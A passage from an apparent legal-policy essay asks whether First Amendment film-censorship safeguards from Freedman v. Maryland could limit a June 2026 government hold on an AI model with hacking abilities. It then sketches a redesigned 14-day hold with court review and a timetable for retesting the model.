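The First Amendment could give developers stronger protection than export law does. Maryland once required cinemas to get a licence from a board of censors for every film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* and held that a system of film censorship needs three safeguards:

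1. The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

If these safeguards applied to AI models, the June order would not meet them, because it had no end date and the government never had to go to court. Anthropic's proposal for provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them would come much closer to meeting them.

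Courts considered this argument in an export case in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, partly because the licensing system lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before that panel could decide. Developers can still use the ruling's reasoning in their arguments, but it does not bind any court.

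A more basic difficulty is that releasing a model may not count as speech at all. The Bernstein panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's weights that way, although researchers do study and modify them. Fable 5 users never received the weights. They paid for a service that wrote answers on request, and no one at Anthropic had read those answers or decided to publish them. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

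Developers can reply that they make many expressive choices when they train a model, such as how it should discuss politics or moral questions. Users also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. This argument seems persuasive if the government bans a model because of the opinions it expresses, but it is much weaker if the government restricts a model because it can break into computers, since the order is then aimed at what the model does.

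Even if a court accepted that a model is speech, *Freedman* might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in parks did not need the same safeguards, because it did not depend on what people planned to say. The government would argue that a limit on a model's hacking ability is also content-neutral. Developers would answer that the rule depends on content, because officials have to look at a model's answers to decide whether it is dangerous.

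*Freedman* is therefore an unreliable basis for challenging a security order. A company has a safer claim if officials punished it for its public statements, because its own speech is clearly protected even if its model's answers are not. Legislators can still write *Freedman*'s safeguards into law, even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

### The June order, redesigned

Suppose Congress had given the Commerce Department an emergency power over AI models, with aviation's short deadlines and a court's approval for anything longer. The events of June 2026 could then have gone like this:

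| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 12 June | Lutnick orders a 14-day hold on Fable 5. The order describes the danger and the test the model must pass to return. |
| 1 | Saturday 13 June | Anthropic receives Amazon's report and the other unclassified evidence. Employees with security clearances hear as much of the rest as officials can safely share. |
| 2 | Sunday 14 June | Last day for Anthropic to ask a judge to lift the hold early. |
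| 5 | Wednesday 17 June | CAISI and an outside evaluator finish trying Amazon's technique on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a small older model. |
| 7 | Friday 19 June | The judge rules on Anthropic's request, using the test results. |
| 10 | Monday 22 June | Last day for the government to ask the court for a longer restriction. |
| 14 | Friday 26 June | The hold ends unless the court has extended it. |

The hold would apply to all ordinary users, so Anthropic would not have to check anyone's nationality. Government testers, including those at UK AISI, would keep their access. Mythos 5 could stay available to its few vetted American partners, because they already had permission to use the abilities that officials feared Fable 5 would leak. Officials worried about a particular foreign customer could order Anthropic to cut off that customer.

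Anthropic could submit a fix at any time. The testers would have three days to check it, and the hold would end if the model passed the test specified in the order. If the testers found a different fault, they would need a new order with its own reasons.

How much time this would have saved depends on how weaker models would have done in the retest. If they had done as well as Anthropic later reported, the judge would have had little reason to continue the hold, and Fable 5 could have returned after about a week instead of the 18 days the controls actually lasted. If Fable 5 alone had succeeded, the court would probably have extended the hold, and Anthropic would still have needed time to train its new classifier. In that case the redesign would have done little to shorten the outage, but the company would have known what it had to fix.

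If the real concern was secret intelligence about Chinese access, the judge would have had to look at that evidence privately and decide whether it justified a hold on every user.

The timetable could also endanger the public, because five days may be too short to test a complicated attack and a slow court could let a dangerous model return on day 14. Allowing the judge one extra week would reduce that risk. Officials might also order one 14-day hold after another, so the law should forbid a second hold based on the same evidence.

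Lutnick could have done much of this without Congress; only the court dates would have needed a new law. The export rules did not prevent him from including an end date, his unclassified reasons and a test for the model's return in his 12 June letter. He could also have asked CAISI, which is part of his department, to run the retest.
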